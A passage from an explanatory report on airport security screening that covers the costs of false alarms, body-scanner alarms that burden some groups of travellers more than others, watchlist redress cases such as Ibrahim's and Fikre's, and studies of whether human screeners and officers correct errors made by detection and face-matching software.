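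### What a busy search table costs

If a lane handles 200 bags an hour and the scanner raises a false alarm on 6% of them, officers search 12 bags an hour. At three minutes per search, that takes 36 minutes of staff time. If the false alarm rate is 20%, they search 40 bags, which takes 120 minutes. Two officers would have to search without a pause, so in practice the lane would need a third. The three minutes are an assumption, and a search that includes a trace test and repacking could well take longer. At five minutes per search, the totals would be 60 and 200 minutes.

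As more bags are flagged, waiting times can grow faster than staff time. Suppose one officer can search 20 bags an hour. If 12 flagged bags arrive per hour at random moments, a traveller waits a little over two minutes on average before her search begins. If 40 arrive per hour, the officer falls 20 bags further behind every hour, and after the first hour the last traveller in line has an hour to wait. A bag search can therefore make a traveller miss her flight if the lane has too few officers.

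The public pays for the staff who handle false alarms. The National Academies committee on checked-baggage scanners reported a TSA estimate that each percentage point of false alarms cost the government millions of dollars a year. Staff time was the main expense, but airports also needed secure rooms for opening bags and a way to track each bag back to its flight.

A rough calculation for cabin bags gives a similar order of magnitude. If 2.5 million travellers a day each carry one bag, a rise of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate means 25,000 more searches a day. At three minutes each, those searches take 1,250 hours, which comes to about $18 million a year at an assumed $40 an hour. Measured costs would be better, but the committee looked for hard data on staffing and found none. The scanners could record false alarms and their causes, but nobody collected and analysed the records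 comprehensively.

False alarms can also make screening less safe. The committee pointed out that time spent on them may take away from work that could detect or deter other threats. In the example above, the higher false alarm rate adds 84 minutes of work every hour. An airport can pay for enough staff to cover this work, but if the number of officers is fixed, they have less attention for other threats. The committee did not measure how many threats officers miss as a result, so the size of the effect is unknown.

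A high false alarm rate also makes it harder to screen for new threats. Each material that engineers add to an explosives detector's definitions may cause more false alarms from harmless items that resemble it, and staff who are already searching as many bags as they can cannot handle the extra alarms. The committee argued that a lower false alarm rate would allow scanners to detect more kinds of explosive.

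### Who sets off the body scanner

In 2022 GAO examined whether TSA's checkpoint practices lead to extra screening more often for some groups of travellers than for others. Its staff visited four airports, held 12 discussion groups with screening officers, and interviewed seven organisations that represent disabled, transgender, Sikh, Muslim and other travellers. In every discussion group, officers said they had seen body scanners alarm frequently on transgender passengers or on passengers with religious headwear or coarse hair.

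For transgender travellers, the alarms were often for the chest or groin. The choice between a male and a female template caused some of them, and prosthetic devices could also set off an alarm. Advocates told GAO that the resulting pat-downs were invasive and traumatic.

According to the officers, alarms caused by coarse hair or heavy braids affect Black women among others. At a congressional hearing in 2019, a representative of the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund said that Black women with natural or braided hair often had to undergo hair pat-downs. A representative of the Sikh Coalition told the same hearing that turbans virtually guarantee additional screening. The Sikh Coalition representative also said that passengers who keep seeing Sikhs, Muslims, Arabs and Hindus set off a supposedly neutral machine may come to regard these groups as dangerous, which harms even those who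 are not searched.

Disabled travellers may have a prosthesis that sets off the scanner, or be unable to hold their arms in the required position. Wheelchair users who cannot use the scanner may have to undergo a pat-down, and sometimes wait a long time for an officer of the same gender. The scanner never examined them, so this is not strictly a false positive, but they face the same search and delay. TSA's assistance service, TSA Cares, received about 25,100 requests in 2021. It asks travellers to apply 72 hours before departure.

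A scanner can burden one group more than another without anyone intending it. Some officers told GAO that these alarms are not discrimination, because the software reacts to anything that differs from an expected pattern, including baggy clothes and sequins. That is a reasonable answer to a charge of deliberate profiling, but it does not show that the burden falls equally.

The interviews are good evidence that the differences exist, since officers who operate the scanners and organisations that criticise them describe the same pattern. But the interviews don't measure how large the differences are. GAO cautioned that they were not a representative sample, and at the time TSA did not collect data across all airports on how many alarms the scanners raised, where on the body the alarms occurred, or the characteristics of the people sent for further screening.

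### What TSA has measured

TSA did measure how often passengers in general receive a pat-down. By June 2023, it had installed new body-scanner software without the gender buttons at about 340 airports. According to GAO, about 27% of passengers screened by the updated machines received a pat-down in observations at about 20 airports in May and June 2023, compared with about 52% in the previous year's assessment.

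This is a large improvement, though some of it may come from differences between the samples. But neither figure is a false alarm rate for the scanner alone, and neither is broken down by group. The average can fall while the gap between groups widens. If 5% of passengers received a pat-down 90% of the time under both versions of the software, the rate for everyone else would have to fall from 50% to about 24% for the overall rate to fall from 52% to 27%. The first group would go from being searched nearly twice as often as other passengers to almost four times as often. Over ten flights a year, a passenger in that group would still receive nine pat-downs, compared with two or three for other passengers.

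In early tests at two airports, TSA's new screening software led to more pat-downs of the groin. TSA officials said they had dealt with the problem and that later tests found no statistically significant increase. In June 2022, the agency clarified that officers may rescan a traveller after an alarm in a sensitive area if the traveller says the officer selected the wrong gender. As of August 2024, TSA planned to analyse how often passengers set off alarms and why, but it had not yet shown GAO that it had used the data to check for discrimination.

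### Why complaints are a poor substitute

Travellers filed 34,542 discrimination complaints with TSA from 2016 to 2021, and in 2021 the rate was about nine per million passengers. In 2019, the most common reason was racial profiling or discrimination, with 1,175 complaints. Four categories related to disability or medical needs, such as wheelchairs and diabetes supplies, had 2,872 in total.

These numbers can't be converted into alarm rates. TSA's records don't readily separate complaints about an officer's remarks from complaints about screening practices, and GAO found that TSA could not analyse how many complaints it had upheld. Complaints are also likely to understate the problem. All seven organisations told GAO that passengers often don't know how to file one. Travellers have 180 days to complain, but an airport may delete the checkpoint video, a main source of evidence, after as few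 as 14 days.

A survey of transgender Americans suggests how large the shortfall could be. Of its 27,715 respondents in 2015, 53% had gone through airport security in the previous year, and 43% of those, about 6,300 people, reported at least one problem there related to their gender identity or expression. The following year, TSA received 131 complaints about the screening of transgender passengers. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, the respondents were not a random sample, and a "problem" could be a rude question without an alarm. Even so, a manager who looked only at complaints would have seen a small fraction of these problems.

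Behaviour detection can also affect some groups more than others. An autistic traveller may fidget or avoid eye contact, and the Sikh Coalition's representative noted that many Sikhs come from cultures in which looking away from an officer is a sign of respect. But behaviour-based referrals fell from 13,187 in 2016 to 506 in 2018, after TSA had ended the separate programme, so body scanners probably affect far more travellers.

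### How a traveller asks for a correction

A mistaken watchlist match will recur on the next trip unless someone changes the records. In the United States, a traveller can apply to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP) if officials repeatedly delay her, send her for extra screening or prevent her from boarding. The agencies that hold the relevant records then review them, and she can use her redress number in later bookings.

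The redress programme works best when the software has confused two people. It is less useful to a person whose own name is on the list by mistake, because the software will keep matching them correctly to an entry that should not be there. Since 2015, American citizens and permanent residents who are denied boarding have been able to use the programme to find out whether they are on the No Fly List. They can also ask for the reasons, though the government may withhold some or all of them for security.

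TRIP replaced an older TSA form in 2007, and the law requires it to be "timely and fair", according to *Ibrahim v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, a 2019 decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The decision also describes what happened to a traveller who used the older form.

### Nine years to correct a form

Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian citizen, was studying for a doctorate at Stanford when an FBI agent nominated her for several watchlists in November 2004. The form listed six databases, and the agent was supposed to tick those in which she should *not* appear. He instead ticked the four he wanted her in, and so placed her on the two he had meant to leave out, the No Fly List and a border inspection list. If an agent ticked nothing, the instructions were to add the person to every appropriate database.

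In January 2005 Ibrahim went to San Francisco airport to fly to a conference in Hawaii. She was recovering from surgery and needed a wheelchair. Airline staff found her name on the list and called the police, who handcuffed her and held her in a cell for about two hours. A government inspector then told her that her name had come off the list. The next day, someone at the airport told her that it was still on the list or had been put back, but let her fly after extra screening. In March, airline staff in Kuala Lumpur refused to let her board when she tried to return to Stanford.

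She applied to TSA for a correction that month. Almost a year later, the agency replied by letter that it had modified records where warranted, but it did not tell her whether hers were among them or whether she was on any list.

By then Ibrahim had sued. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security* (2014) describes the years of litigation that followed, including two appeals over whether she could bring her claims and long disputes over secret evidence. The judge asked the press and public to leave the courtroom at least ten times during a five-day trial. According to Techdirt's *Court Says FBI Agent's Wrong Checkmark Put Woman On No Fly List* (2014), the agent learned of his mistake only when lawyers questioned him under oath, a few months before the ruling. But the Ninth Circuit found that the government had known from the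 start that she did not belong on the No Fly List. If so, it was harder to make the government disclose the error than to discover it.

At the trial in December 2013, the government conceded that Ibrahim was not a threat to national security. Salon's *No-fly list nightmare's suspicious explanation* (2014) reports that Judge William Alsup compared the agent's error to "a surgeon amputating the wrong digit". He ordered the government to correct every watchlist and database and certify that it had done so (quoted by the advocacy site Papers, Please!, 2014). Correcting one database would not have been enough, because the central database exports its entries to other agencies and foreign governments. Five years after the ruling, the United States still had not allowed her to return.

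The airline's system correctly identified Ibrahim as the person on the list, so better matching software would not have helped her. The check-in clerk could neither see why she was listed nor remove her. Most travellers could not bring a lawsuit like hers. Her law firm worked without pay in the hope of recovering its fees, and the trial judge cut its claim by almost 90% before the appeals court ordered a new calculation.

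The government can correct a mistake quickly when it has a reason to. Another government error kept Ibrahim's daughter, an American citizen, from boarding her flight to testify at the trial. Officials corrected it soon after a judge started asking questions, but she still missed the hearing. Ibrahim's own case is extreme and does not show how many people are listed by mistake. People who never learn that they are listed cannot challenge the listing in court.

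### When the government removes a name during a lawsuit

The case of Yonas Fikre, an American citizen from Portland, Oregon, concerns whether a court can still hear a traveller's challenge to his placement on the No Fly List after the government has taken him off it. He alleges that FBI agents told him during a trip to Sudan that he was on the list, and offered to help remove him if he informed on members of his mosque. He refused. He also alleges that authorities in the United Arab Emirates later detained him for 106 days at the FBI's request. Unable to fly home, he stayed in Sweden until 2015.

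According to ABA Journal's *Man who claimed US wanted him to spy on mosque can pursue*, the government placed Fikre on the No Fly List in 2010 and removed him in 2016, after he sued. It then argued that a court had nothing left to decide, and promised not to relist him based on the information it had at the time. According to the question for review in the U.S. Supreme Court's *FBI v. Fikre* (2023), people sometimes come off the list during a lawsuit, and two other appeals courts had treated such a promise as the end of the case.

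In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously let Yonas Fikre continue his suit over his placement on the No Fly List, even though the government had since removed him. The government had not shown that it would keep him off the list if he did the same things again, such as attending the same mosque. The ruling makes it harder for the government to end a case by removing a name without explaining why it was there. It doesn't establish that Fikre was a false positive, because no court had yet tested his allegations.

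In her statement to senators, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, called redress at the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI "already very weak." She expects opaque AI systems to weaken it further and wants the agencies to redesign their procedures with such systems in mind. Ibrahim's case gives this concern some support. Her lawyers could eventually find a form and question the man who had filled it in. If an opaque model had flagged her instead, there might have been no comparable document to find.

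### Are the costs worth paying?

By the cost-ratio rule, a $5 bag check is easily worthwhile, but the case for pat-downs is less clear. Suppose a body scanner finds 90% of bombs and its false alarms account for the whole 27% pat-down rate. If a miss costs $1 billion and one traveller in 10 million carries a bomb, a pat-down is worthwhile if it costs less than about $330. If only three travellers in a billion carry a bomb, the limit falls to $10. The true limit may be higher, because the calculation leaves out deterrence, but many people would surely pay more than $10 to avoid a pat-down of the groin.

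What travellers pay for faster service suggests roughly how much they value avoiding the smaller burdens, such as delay. At CLEAR's typical price of $209 a year, a member who passes 20 checkpoints pays about $10 each time to shorten the identity check. But these members value their time highly, and the price doesn't measure how much people value physical privacy. Opinion polls could mislead for a different reason. A large majority could sincerely approve of pat-downs because they rarely receive one, while the people who receive one on nearly every trip would barely affect the result.

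Some of these harms can be reduced without missing any more threats. Adding an officer at the search table shortens the wait, and a private room makes a pat-down less humiliating. Taking Ibrahim off the No Fly List in January 2005 would not have let an attacker through.

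## Does a human override catch the machine's mistakes?

People who review a machine's decisions catch some of its mistakes, but in most experiments they also reverse many of its correct decisions. When researchers hid bombs in electronic devices, professional screeners who could cancel the machine's alarms found fewer bombs than the machine had marked. Reviewers did much better in some other tasks, so the conditions they work under matter a great deal.

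A screener improves on the machine when she cancels a false alarm or finds a threat it missed. She can also make the result worse by cancelling a true alarm or stopping a harmless bag the machine had passed. The number of false alarms screeners cancel is therefore a poor measure of how well overrides work, because someone who cancelled every alarm would get a perfect score.

### Bombs inside laptops

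Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, wanted to know whether passengers could leave laptops in their bags if the scanner had explosives detection software. They recruited 100 professional screeners at an international airport and analysed the results of 98. Each screener examined 384 X-ray images on a simulator, with up to 15 seconds per image, a limit many airports also use. Of these, 16 contained a bomb, 16 a gun and 16 a knife. They had built each weapon into a laptop or another device, such as a kettle or a speakerphone.

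One group worked without software and saw the electronics in separate trays. The other two groups saw red frames around possible explosives, one with the electronics in trays and the other with them inside packed bags. Experts drew the frames by hand to imitate a system with a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 9%, so frames appeared on 12 of the 16 bombs and on 34 harmless images. The researchers told the screeners these rates and let them practise on 56 images with feedback.

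The table converts the percentages in the study into the average number of bombs per screener.

| What happened to the 16 bombs | Electronics in trays | Electronics in bags |
|---|---|---|
| The machine marked the bomb and the screener agreed | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| The machine marked it but the screener cancelled the alarm | 5.0 (42% of marked bombs) | 6.5 (54%) |
| The machine missed it but the screener found it | 1.6 | 0.7 |
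| Both missed it | 2.4 (60% of unmarked bombs) | 3.3 (82%) |

The machine alone marked 12 bombs. Together with the screeners, it caught about 8.6 when the electronics were in trays and 6.2 when they were in bags. For every unmarked bomb the screeners found, they cancelled the alarm on about three marked bombs when the electronics were in trays and about nine when they were in bags.

The screeners cancelled a far larger share of false alarms than of true ones, but a cancellation was still only weak evidence that the image contained no bomb. When the electronics were in trays, screeners cancelled 87% of false alarms and 42% of true ones, so a cancellation only halved the odds that the image contained a bomb. When the electronics were in bags, screeners cancelled 92% of false alarms, and a cancellation reduced the odds by about 40%.

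When the electronics were in trays, screeners who had the software found more bombs than those who worked without it, but fewer than the software alone. They also stopped more harmless items than screeners without it, though no more than the software alone would have stopped.

### Did false alarms teach the screeners to ignore true ones?

Huegli and colleagues interpret the cancelled bomb alarms as a cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore true alarms after experiencing many false ones. Only 12 of the 46 alarms in their experiment were true, so a screener who wanted to be right as often as possible could have cancelled them all and been correct about three-quarters of the time.

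However, a cancelled bomb alarm does not prove a cry-wolf effect. Trained screeners learn to recognise a bomb's usual parts, which are a power source, a detonator and wires, but these are much less conspicuous inside a laptop. A screener could take an alarm seriously, look carefully, see only a laptop and cancel the alarm. The experiment suggests that this happened, because screeners cancelled more true alarms when the electronics were in bags than when they were in trays, even though the machine's error rates were the same.

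A better test varies how often the alarms are true. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) did this with 122 screeners and three simulated explosives detection systems in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021) gives the rates.

| Simulated system | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that were true | Share of alarms that screeners followed |
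|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to scanners then in use | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Active for only a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The screeners followed alarms about as often as the alarms were true, which fits the cry-wolf explanation. But part of the pattern is arithmetic. The last column combines true and false alarms, and screeners follow true ones more often, so the figure would rise with the share of true alarms even if their attitude never changed. If screeners always followed 70% of true alarms and 12% of false ones, they would follow 29% of all alarms when 30% were true and 41% when half were true. The actual increase was larger, so false alarms probably did make the screeners more dismissive, but by less than it appears from the table.

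The type of threat also mattered. With the system that had a 20% false alarm rate, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms for bare explosives, which have no wires or detonator and often look like a harmless organic mass. But screeners found between 79% and 88% of complete bombs, depending on the system, even when the software marked only about a fifth of them. Screeners are thus more useful as a check when they can recognise the threat themselves than when it is a plain block of material, where the software can measure something they cannot judge by eye.

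### Did the screeners rely on the machine to find everything?

Automation bias, or deferring to the machine, can cause commission errors, in which a person acts on a false alarm, and omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. Screeners in the 2022 experiment made few commission errors, following only 13% of false alarms in trays and 8% in bags. They missed 60% of the unmarked bombs in trays and 82% of those in bags, which Huegli and colleagues classify as omission errors.

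These figures probably overstate the bias. With the electronics in trays, screeners without the software found fewer bombs than the 54% found by the aided group, so they missed more than 46%. Many of the unmarked bombs in the aided group were presumably just hard to see. For electronics inside bags, the experiment had no unaided group, so its results cannot show how much of the 82% was due to the software. A follow-up could settle this by showing the same packed bags to screeners with and without the frames.

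Whatever the cause, these screeners were a poor backup for bombs that the machine missed. They had reason to rely on it, because only four of the 338 images without a frame contained a bomb. People who learn from experience gradually come to trust an unframed image and distrust an alarm, and both habits usually give the right answer. They are dangerous at a checkpoint because the rare exceptions do far more harm than the ordinary cases.

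Asking screeners whether they trust the software may not show airports how they use it. After the test, 59 of the aided screeners answered a questionnaire about the software's trustworthiness. Their answers had no statistically significant relationship with how often they followed its alarms or relied on it when it raised none.

### When the frame is around the wrong object

A scanner may mistake a block of chocolate for an explosive and put a frame around it when the same bag also contains a knife. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested whether such a misplaced frame, or miscue, makes screeners overlook the real threat.

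The analysis covered 99 professional screeners, each of whom examined 534 images. The simulated explosives software again had a hit rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 7%. One group saw false alarms only on harmless bags, another saw only miscues, which were false alarms on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, and a third saw a mixture. Screeners who saw miscues found fewer knives, a difference of about eight percentage points between groups. The effect on guns, which are easier to recognise, was less clear.

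One explanation is that screeners stop searching once they have dealt with the marked object. The team suggests testing this with eye tracking, since response times did not differ between the groups. If so, this failure differs from the cry-wolf effect, because the screener pays attention to the alarm and may even judge it correctly. A screener who cancels the alarm for the chocolate is right that it is not an explosive, but also lets the knife through to the aircraft.

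The overall effect at an airport would probably be smaller than in the experiment. In the group that saw only miscues, half of the images with knives had a miscue. If those miscues accounted for the whole difference of eight points, screeners missed about 16 more knives in every 100 knife images with a miscue. At a checkpoint with a false alarm rate of 7%, only about 7% of bags with knives would have a miscue, which would lower the overall hit rate for knives by about one point. But the effect on each of those bags could be stronger, because the researchers expect miscues to mislead screeners more when threats are rarer.

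The same experiment contains the best evidence for human screeners. They found 90% to 93% of the bombs, although the software marked only 75%. Even if they followed every true alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the unmarked bombs, compared with 40% for trays and 18% for bags in the 2022 experiment. The bombs in the later experiment were not hidden in electronics, so their parts were probably easier to recognise. The researchers also excluded seven screeners with unusually low detection rates, which makes the group look somewhat better than an airport's real staff, but excluding them can't explain most of the gap between the two experiments. A human check adds protection against bombs that trained people can recognise.

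### Why rare threats make these results hard to apply

In all these experiments, threats were far more common than they are at an airport. Bombs appeared in 4.2% of the images in the 2022 experiment, and prohibited items of any kind in 12.5%. In the 2025 experiment, 24% of images contained a prohibited item. Researchers need to include threats this often because a screener can examine only a few hundred images an hour. If one real bag in 10 million contained a bomb, as in the earlier calculations, a screener who examined 100,000 bags a year would see one bomb every 100 years on average.

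People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as visible. This problem is separate from the cry-wolf effect and automation bias, and it can occur without any software. A screener who has seen thousands of harmless bags may search less thoroughly or need stronger evidence before she calls something a threat. None of the three baggage experiments varied the share of threats independently of the software, so they do not measure this effect. Huegli and colleagues cite earlier research on it and expect screeners would have found fewer items if threats had been rarer.

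Airports try to counteract the problem with threat image projection, in which software inserts recorded images of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of real bags. Together with covert tests, this raises the share of images with a prohibited item to about 2% to 4%. According to CASRA, about 1% to 2% of images contain a simulated explosive. That is closer to the share in the experiments, but even at 1%, about 92% of alarms from a system with the 2022 error rates would be false, compared with 74% in the simulator. If distrust grows with the share of false alarms, screeners at an airport would cancel even more true alarms.

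Screeners might also do better at work, where a missed bomb could kill people, unlike on a simulator. Newer CT scanners may also have false alarm rates below 5%, which would give staff less reason to dismiss alarms. On the other hand, the volunteers sat in a quiet room without passengers waiting. The experiments are good evidence that screeners cancel true alarms, but not of the exact percentage they would cancel at a checkpoint.

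### Can an officer correct a face matcher?

Almost all travellers whom a face matcher fails to recognise are honest, so the officer who checks them may come to assume that "no match" means bad lighting or an old picture. The officer may then let through an impostor whom the software correctly flagged. This could also happen if the officer is bad at comparing faces.

A human override catches many of the machine's mistakes, but officers also make their own. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports that officers who issue passports accepted 14% of "fraudulent" photographs, which showed someone other than the person standing in front of them. The officers were no more accurate than a group of students. If airport officers did equally well, about one in seven impostors whom the software had flagged would still get through.

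White and colleagues found that some passport officers were very accurate, but that accuracy was not related to how long officers had worked or how they had been trained. They suggest that agencies select people for their ability to match faces.

*Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports experiments in which volunteers matched faces with help from a simulated recognition system. As in the baggage experiment with trays, people did better with the system's help than without it, but never as well as the system alone. In one version, the system made errors only on face pairs that people judge correctly more than 89% of the time. This should have made its errors easy to catch, but participants often failed to correct them and also overruled many of its correct answers.

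### The hardest errors are the ones that remain

An officer could also catch the opposite mistake, a false match. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this. The researchers ran passport-style photographs of 2,091 people through four commercial face matchers. They then picked pairs of different people whom the software would have accepted as the same person at various thresholds, choosing the most similar pairs in each range.

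They showed these pairs to 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs from one of the matchers, nine of different people and three of the same person. The volunteers had no time limit and did not see the machine's answer.

At the loosest thresholds, where the software falsely matches between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, the volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches. At the strictest thresholds, where the rate is between one in 100,000 and one in a million, they wrongly accepted 21%. A strict threshold rejects people who look only moderately alike, so the remaining false matches are between people who look very alike, whom humans also find hard to tell apart. If TSA's document readers run at a false match rate of one in 100,000 or lower, as their algorithm did in NIST's tests, officers would face the kind of pairs on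 which the volunteers did worst.

A looser threshold would still let more errors through overall, even though reviewers would catch a larger share of them. Suppose the software compares a million pairs of strangers. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, it makes 1,000 errors, and reviewers who accept 8.5% of them let 85 through. At one in 100,000, it makes ten errors, and reviewers who accept 21% let about two through.

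The share of false matches that reviewers accepted also differed by nearly a factor of two depending on the matching algorithm, although all four algorithms had comparable accuracy. An airport that relies on human review should therefore test both how many errors its algorithm makes and how well people can spot them.

The volunteers did well at rejecting false matches, but they also wrongly rejected 33% of the pairs that showed the same person. The pairs were deliberately difficult, and the high share showing different people may have encouraged the volunteers to answer "different". At a checkpoint, nearly everyone is the person on their document, so officers would presumably reject fewer honest travellers but accept more impostors.

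Showing human reviewers the machine's decision might help when impostors are so rare. Mueller (2024) reports such a benefit in *Automated face recognition assists with low prevalence face identity mismatches*. Unlike people, software isn't subject to boredom after thousands of honest travellers. But this help differs from human oversight because here the machine is correcting the human.

### How a displayed answer changes what people see

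*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested what happens when reviewers see an answer before giving their own. The researchers asked 376 volunteers to judge 12 pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certainly different people to certainly the same person. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to either a computer or a human.

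Each pair of faces had the label "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the label contained no useful information. It still moved their judgements by a full step on the scale, for example from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces were the same person. The effect was about the same for labels from a computer and from a human, although volunteers said they trusted computers more.

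Volunteers distinguished true pairs from false ones just as well with the label as without it, which suggests they were looking just as carefully. The label instead changed how much resemblance they required before calling two faces the same, much like adjusting the threshold in the software. Telling officers to pay more attention may therefore not remove the bias.

An officer who is unsure is usually right to agree with a matcher that is correct more than 99% of the time. But she will then also agree with it in many of the cases where it is wrong, which are the only cases where her review could help. TSA officers see the matcher's result along with the photographs, so they would probably catch fewer false matches than the volunteers in the 2026 study, who did not see the result.

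People rely more on the machine's answer when faces are harder to judge. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found this effect with masked faces. As with electronics in bags, where screeners deferred more to the software when it raised no alarm, people relied on the machine most when they were least able to check it.

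An officer could instead judge the faces before seeing the machine's answer. In research with NIST, 184 people compared faces, including 87 trained forensic examiners. ID Tech Wire reports that an expert combined with an algorithm performed better than two experts together. A NIST engineer suggested that humans and machines use different strategies. If so, they make different errors, and combining their judgements can cancel some of them out. However, forensic examiners have far more skill and time than an officer at a podium, so the result shows that the combination can help but not how well it would work at an airport.

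### A case in which staff did catch errors

A software fault at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created an unplanned test of human oversight. The software helps staff decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate by giving each report a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases get a "mandatory" flag, which staff can override only with a supervisor's approval. For a time, the software miscalculated some of its inputs and showed wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

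Staff investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory flag, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were even better at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Caseworkers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports with underestimated scores and for 15% of the rest, so the staff had picked out reports that other people also judged to be serious.

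This evidence comes from real decisions, unlike that from the airport experiments. But staff still followed more than half of the wrong mandatory flags. The researchers studied past events they had not controlled, and most of the errors were small. A score counted as "wrong" if it differed from the one the software should have displayed, which may not have matched the child's true risk.

The working conditions were also very different from those at a checkpoint. Staff had heard the caller's account and could look up the original records, so they still had access to the right information when the score was wrong. They had time to read the records and had learned to make such decisions before the software existed. They investigated about 45% of reports, so serious cases were a normal part of their work. A bag screener has a few seconds and mostly works from the same X-ray image as the software,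 and almost all the bags she sees are harmless.

### What makes an override real

The experiments suggest five things that a person needs in order to correct a machine.

| Condition | What it requires | How it can fail at a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Long enough to examine the case separately from the machine's answer | A screener has 15 seconds per image and a growing queue |
| Independent information | Something the machine did not use, or a judgement made before seeing its answer | The officer sees "match" and the two photographs at the same moment |
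| Skill | The ability to recognise the errors that this machine makes | A bare explosive looks like food, or an impostor closely resembles the owner of the passport |
| Authority | The power to reverse the decision without being punished for it | An officer needs a supervisor for every exception, or managers count only delays |
| Feedback | Learning later which decisions were right | A screener who cancels a true alarm never finds out |

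The conditions do not substitute for each other. The volunteers who compared faces had unlimited time and still made many errors, so a longer time limit would not make up for a lack of skill. In Allegheny County, staff rejected about a third of the mandatory flags even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so. An override can work even if using it takes some extra effort, as long as staff have good information of their own.

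Independent information is probably the hardest to provide from an X-ray image alone. A screener may notice wires that the explosives software ignores, so she can find complete bombs that it misses, but she can judge a plain block of material only by its appearance. An officer who opens the bag can smell the block, read its label or swab it for traces of explosives. The officer's override is therefore often more effective than the screener's, even if both have the same formal authority.

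Feedback at a checkpoint also pushes staff toward leniency, because over a year an officer sees thousands of her false alarms and perhaps none of her misses. Threat image projection can correct this if the system tells the screener when she has missed an inserted item. To train her in handling alarms, the system should put an alarm frame around some inserted items and leave others unmarked, so that she learns when she has cancelled a true alarm and when she has relied on a machine that missed something.

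An airport can measure whether its override works by recording the machine's answer and the officer's decision separately in covert tests. For example, the machine might mark 80 of 100 test bombs. If officers cancel 10 of those alarms and find 12 of the 20 unmarked bombs, the checkpoint catches 82, two more than the machine marked. If they cancel 30 alarms and find four unmarked bombs, it catches 54, which is 26 fewer than the machine marked. The airport would need the same comparison for harmless bags, where cancelled alarms save searches. Without separate records, it would know only the totals, and could not tell whether to improve the machine or its officers' working conditions.

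## Should a machine's alarm always lead to a search?

The evidence favours searching every cabin bag that the machine flags for explosive material, even if the image screener thinks the alarm is false. The case for searching every flagged bag is weaker when the alarm is for a gun or knife. For both kinds of alarm, the strength of the case depends on how many harmless bags the machine flags.

### What the screener may and may not do

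Under automated referral, the screener can send additional bags to be searched but cannot clear a bag that the software has flagged. She still has to examine every image for guns, knives and any bombs the software misses. Another officer searches the referred bags and decides what happens to them.

Referral and on-screen alarm resolution differ only when the machine raises an alarm and the screener believes the bag is harmless. Referral sends the bag to the search table, while on-screen resolution returns it to its owner.

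CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) presents two alternative ways to introduce referral. The lane can divert marked bags automatically, or the airport can instruct screeners to send every marked bag to search. Both should give the same result on a quiet day, but screeners working under an instruction still have a cancel button and may press it when the queue is long.

### What countries do now

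Many countries already require bags that trigger an explosives alarm to be referred for a search. According to CASRA, airports in most countries use explosives detection for cabin bags this way, while some countries let screeners resolve alarms on screen. The consultancy Point FWD also writes, in *Human-machine interaction in future AvSec screening*, that many countries do not allow on-screen resolution. Huegli and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some countries still use it because searching every falsely flagged bag can slow the checkpoint.

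None of these sources names a country on either side or gives a count, so the public record shows only the general pattern. Travellers cannot easily work out the local rule either, because when an officer opens a bag, its owner does not know whether a screener could have cancelled the alarm.

### Three arrangements compared at two airports

*Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared screening without software, on-screen alarm resolution and automated referral in two experiments with professional screeners from two international airports. Automated referral gave the best detection but produced slightly more false alarms, at a level the researchers considered acceptable for a working checkpoint.

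Experienced screeners were good at finding complete bombs without software, and the software improved only their detection of bare explosives. It helped screeners with less than a year in the job detect both. Bare explosives matter because, as CASRA points out, someone could combine them with the other parts of a bomb after the checkpoint. The screeners at the two airports also differed in their familiarity with such software, so it is hard to say how much of the difference in results was due to experience.

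Part of referral's advantage follows from the rule itself. Because screeners cannot cancel an alarm, every bomb the machine marks reaches the search table. It is less certain how well screeners will keep examining unmarked bags and how many more harmless bags officers will have to search.

### How large the trade-off could be

The figures for referral below are estimates derived from Huegli and colleagues' 2022 experiment with bombs hidden in laptops and other devices. They did not report these figures themselves, because they tested only on-screen resolution.

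Let h be the machine's hit rate, c the share of marked bombs on which screeners followed the alarm, and u the share of unmarked bombs that they found themselves. The share of bombs that reach the search table is

on-screen resolution: h × c + (1 − h) × u

automated referral: h + (1 − h) × u.

The same formulas give the false alarm rate if the three letters stand for the corresponding shares of harmless images. The machine marked 9% of harmless images. When electronics were in separate trays, screeners followed 13% of these false alarms and flagged 9% of the unmarked harmless images. When electronics were inside bags, those shares were 8% and 3%.

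| | On-screen alarm resolution | Automated referral (derived) |
|---|---|---|
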